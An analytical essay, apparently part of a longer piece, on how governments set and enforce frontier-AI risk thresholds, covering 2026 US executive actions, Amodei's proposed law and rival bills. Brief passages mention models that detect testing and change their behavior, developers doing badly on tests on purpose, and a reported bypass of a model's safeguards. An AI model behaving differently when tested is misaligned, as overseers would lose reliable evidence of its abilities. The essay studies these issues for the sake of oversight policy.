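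Governments can also arrange for faster updates. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, after which the Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six systems of AI oversight, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A legislature could similarly write a formula into law, such as one that divides the computing threshold by three every January unless the regulator objects.

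### When good results bring stricter rules

A regulator that responds to test results gives companies a reason to do badly on the tests. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the way Soviet planners raised a factory's target whenever it produced more than expected, which taught managers to hold back production.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calculated how much this weakens a manager's incentive. Suppose the manager earns a bonus of b for each unit above target, a fraction λ of any excess is added to next year's target, and r is the annual discount rate. An extra unit earns b now but reduces later bonuses by raising later targets, so its net value is only b/(1 + λ/r). If λ is one half and r is 10 percent, the unit is worth one sixth of b.

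For an AI developer, evidence that its model is dangerous is the equivalent of extra output. The developer could limit this evidence by testing briefly or making little effort to draw out the model's full ability. It can't easily hide abilities it wants to sell, but customers don't pay for help with biological weapons and never see models used only internally, so the ratchet is likely to do the most damage where the danger is greatest. The ratchet could also discourage new safeguards, because a developer that proves an expensive one works may have to keep using it.

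Self-set thresholds create the same temptation, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic could relieve the pressure by rewriting its policy, but a company that can't rewrite the law can only adjust the test results. A threshold set by a government therefore needs outside testers even more than a self-set one does. Even good testers may get misleading results, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behavior, as Rost notes.

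### Regulators have weaknesses too

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. The FDA copes with medical AI because most of the devices it reviews do one narrow task. According to Rost, it had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI. An agency judging frontier models would have to recruit people from a few companies or rely on what those companies told it. Either makes it more likely that the regulated companies will come to steer the regulator (regulatory capture).

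Industry influence was visible in the drafting of the June 2026 executive order on AI. The White House invited executives to a signing in May, then canceled it after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (EDUCAUSE) reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. They may have been right, but Musk and Zuckerberg run companies whose models the government would review.

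Governments also have the time-inconsistency problem that delegation is meant to solve. Kydland and Prescott illustrated it with a government that couldn't stick to its flood-plain policy. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, according to Mondaq, which also ended its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that had spent heavily to comply would have wasted the money, so one that had expected a repeal and waited would have been better off.

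The same administration then reversed itself in June 2026. Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Claude Mythos. These capabilities were new information, so the reversal isn't a pure case of time inconsistency. But both changes needed only a president's signature, so people who plan around a federal threshold have to allow for another change.

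### The federal government's actions in summer 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. The government therefore sets the threshold, but a developer whose model crosses it has no formal duty.

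Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

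Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the administration had used export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

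Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In return for the lifting of restrictions, it had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if Anthropic doesn't keep these commitments or if circumstances change.

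On 26 June, before Anthropic's models were back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. They still hadn't published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

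Commentators who disagree about much else called this licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up a mandatory approval system while calling it voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any permit process without a plausible basis in statute. A developer could have tested that argument in court, but it would have had to stay off the market or defy the government while it waited for a ruling.

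The suspension probably cost Anthropic far more than any fine under state law would have. Anthropic's revenue was $90 million a day, or about $1.7 billion over the nineteen days. If the suspension cost it even a tenth of that, it lost around $170 million, 170 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

On the five points, the federal system looks strong on cost and weak on most of the others. The NSA's director sets the threshold and can apparently change it at any time. The Commerce Department acted on a safeguard failure that may have had nothing to do with that threshold. On rivals, officials can pressure any American company, but they dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately, through private letters and requests.

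### Can an unpublished standard do the work of a threshold?

An unpublished standard can stop a release, but a threshold is also supposed to help a developer prepare before it finishes a model, and secrecy makes this harder. Suppose basic safeguards cost a developer 2 units, strong ones cost 6, and a suspension for using basic safeguards on a model above the threshold costs 20. If the government publishes the threshold, the developer spends 6 on models above it and 2 on the rest.

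A secret threshold can make a developer too cautious about some models and not cautious enough about others. If the developer thinks a model has an even chance of being above the threshold, basic safeguards have an expected cost of 2 + 10 = 12, so it spends 6 instead, although half of these models don't need it. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, basic safeguards have an expected cost of 2 + 2 = 4, so it spends only 2, and one such model in ten reaches the market with safeguards that are too weak.

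The best argument for keeping a test secret is that developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, or adjust it until it falls just under the threshold. Hackers might also learn something from a public test of hacking ability. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) shows that the government can publish a threshold and still keep the test secret. For decades, public export rules have specified the encryption strength or hardware performance that requires a license, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise publish a description of the hacking ability that triggers review, along with a deadline for its decision.

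The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies may know roughly where the threshold is, which would help them prepare. Others who rely on thresholds wouldn't benefit. A rival couldn't tell whether officials were holding every company to the same standard, and a legislator couldn't tell whether they were enforcing it at all.

Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favoritism. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company had sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order had more to do with this feud than with the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's.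 Outsiders cannot tell whether favoritism played a part without a published standard. The doubt matters even if officials acted fairly, because a penalty deters only developers that believe they can avoid it by complying.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarize:

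1. Developers must assess risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test models, and the results can block a release.
3. Outside evaluators must have access inside the company similar to an employee's.
4. Developers must wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
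5. The government can block training or deployment if a model passes set capability levels without matching progress in safeguards.

The fifth principle is an if-then commitment turned into law. It would bind rivals and take the final decision away from the developer, but much depends on who writes the capability levels. If developers write them, the law would resemble California's with a stronger penalty, while an agency that writes them would have to keep them current.

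Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes the proposal as setting an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Amodei compares the legally required wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the rule gets stricter as development speeds up, without anyone having to amend it, whereas a computing threshold needs regular correction. If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a 60-day wait leaves each model only half of that time to help build its successor. If automation shortens the cycle to 60 days, the model can't help with its immediate successor at all.

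The trigger would still need a definition, because a developer could produce a series of slightly better models and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Measuring each new model against the last one to complete its wait would prevent this, and evaluators inside the company could check that the developer had respected the wait. The developer could still use its older models during the wait.

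Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had attacked Anthropic's earlier draft bill, strongly agreed with both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Liability would help when the rules go out of date, because a company couldn't defend itself simply by showing that it had met an old standard.

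### The October draft and the proposed ban

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, was considerably weaker. According to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

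The draft also required less than Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for in June. He wanted testing by a government agency or by organizations the government authorized and inspected. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risk, and he did not mention imminence. In less than six months, Anthropic went from approved testers to unlicensed ones and back. The next bill it circulates will be better evidence than the essays of how much weight to give its support for regulation.

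Requiring the government to go to court first would have protected developers against orders like the one in June, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection. But if a judge must first find that a catastrophe is imminent, the order may come too late. As a compromise, the Center for American Progress suggests letting the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could then act within hours but would still have to justify the restriction.

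A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems too powerful for humans to control. Reason reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some safety experts share the sponsors' view that Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

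A ban gives officials less room to back down, because they don't have to weigh each model's commercial value against its risk. In Rogoff's terms, it is like appointing a central banker who cares only about inflation. A ban would work well if superintelligent AI is nearly always too dangerous to build, but badly if a safe way to build it appeared. The list of precursors could also become outdated quickly. Reason argued that it would criminalize AI that already exists, and if so, Congress would face immediate pressure to rewrite it.

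| | Amodei's five principles | Anthropic's October draft | Sanders and Casar's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold | Congress in outline, with details probably left to an agency | Congress | Congress |
| Who judges | Agencies or licensed testers | Unlicensed evaluators, then a court before any block | Probably the new department and the courts |
| Who can change it, and how fast | An agency can extend the wait; other changes may need Congress | Congress, so slowly | Congress, so slowly |
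| What a breach costs | A blocked model, plus ordinary liability | A court order blocking the model, if the danger is imminent | Prosecution |
| Whether it binds rivals | All frontier developers under US law | Same | Everyone under US law |

Amodei's plan does best on the second and third points, because independent testers would judge models and an agency could respond quickly. But it is still an outline, and the draft bill showed how much an outline can change when it is turned into legal text. The ban does best on cost and is the hardest to relax, but it is also hard for Congress to correct.

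### Is this regulatory capture?

Axios's December article *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge being that leading companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, said Amodei had not addressed how to keep the regulators honest.

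Testing is a bigger burden for small companies. If testing cost $10 million per model, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its $35 billion yearly revenue on each one, while a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent. Anthropic has also promised "substantial financial backing" for its June proposals, so it will have influence over the details.

A law could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California does for most of its duties. The wait would also be hardest on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. The capture argument looks strongest against rules that let incumbents choose their own evaluators or that replace stricter state laws. Those features were more prominent in the October draft than in the November plan.

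Companies can capture a regulator by getting rules written for them or by getting rules removed. Sacks's charge also addresses only the first, and he had himself joined the pressure that preceded the June order's shorter review period. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, published reasons for each decision and a ban on testers holding shares in developers would make both kinds of capture harder.

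### Rivals in other countries

None of the American proposals binds Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay to the next frontier model would use up a quarter to half of that lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the wait applies only to research on improving future models. To protect the lead, Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centers, and act against companies that copy American models by training on their output.

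This makes the proposed law depend on a competitor too. If export controls worked poorly and Chinese models caught up, developers would ask Congress to shorten the wait, with the same argument they used to relax their own promises. Congress would at least have to vote publicly to agree.
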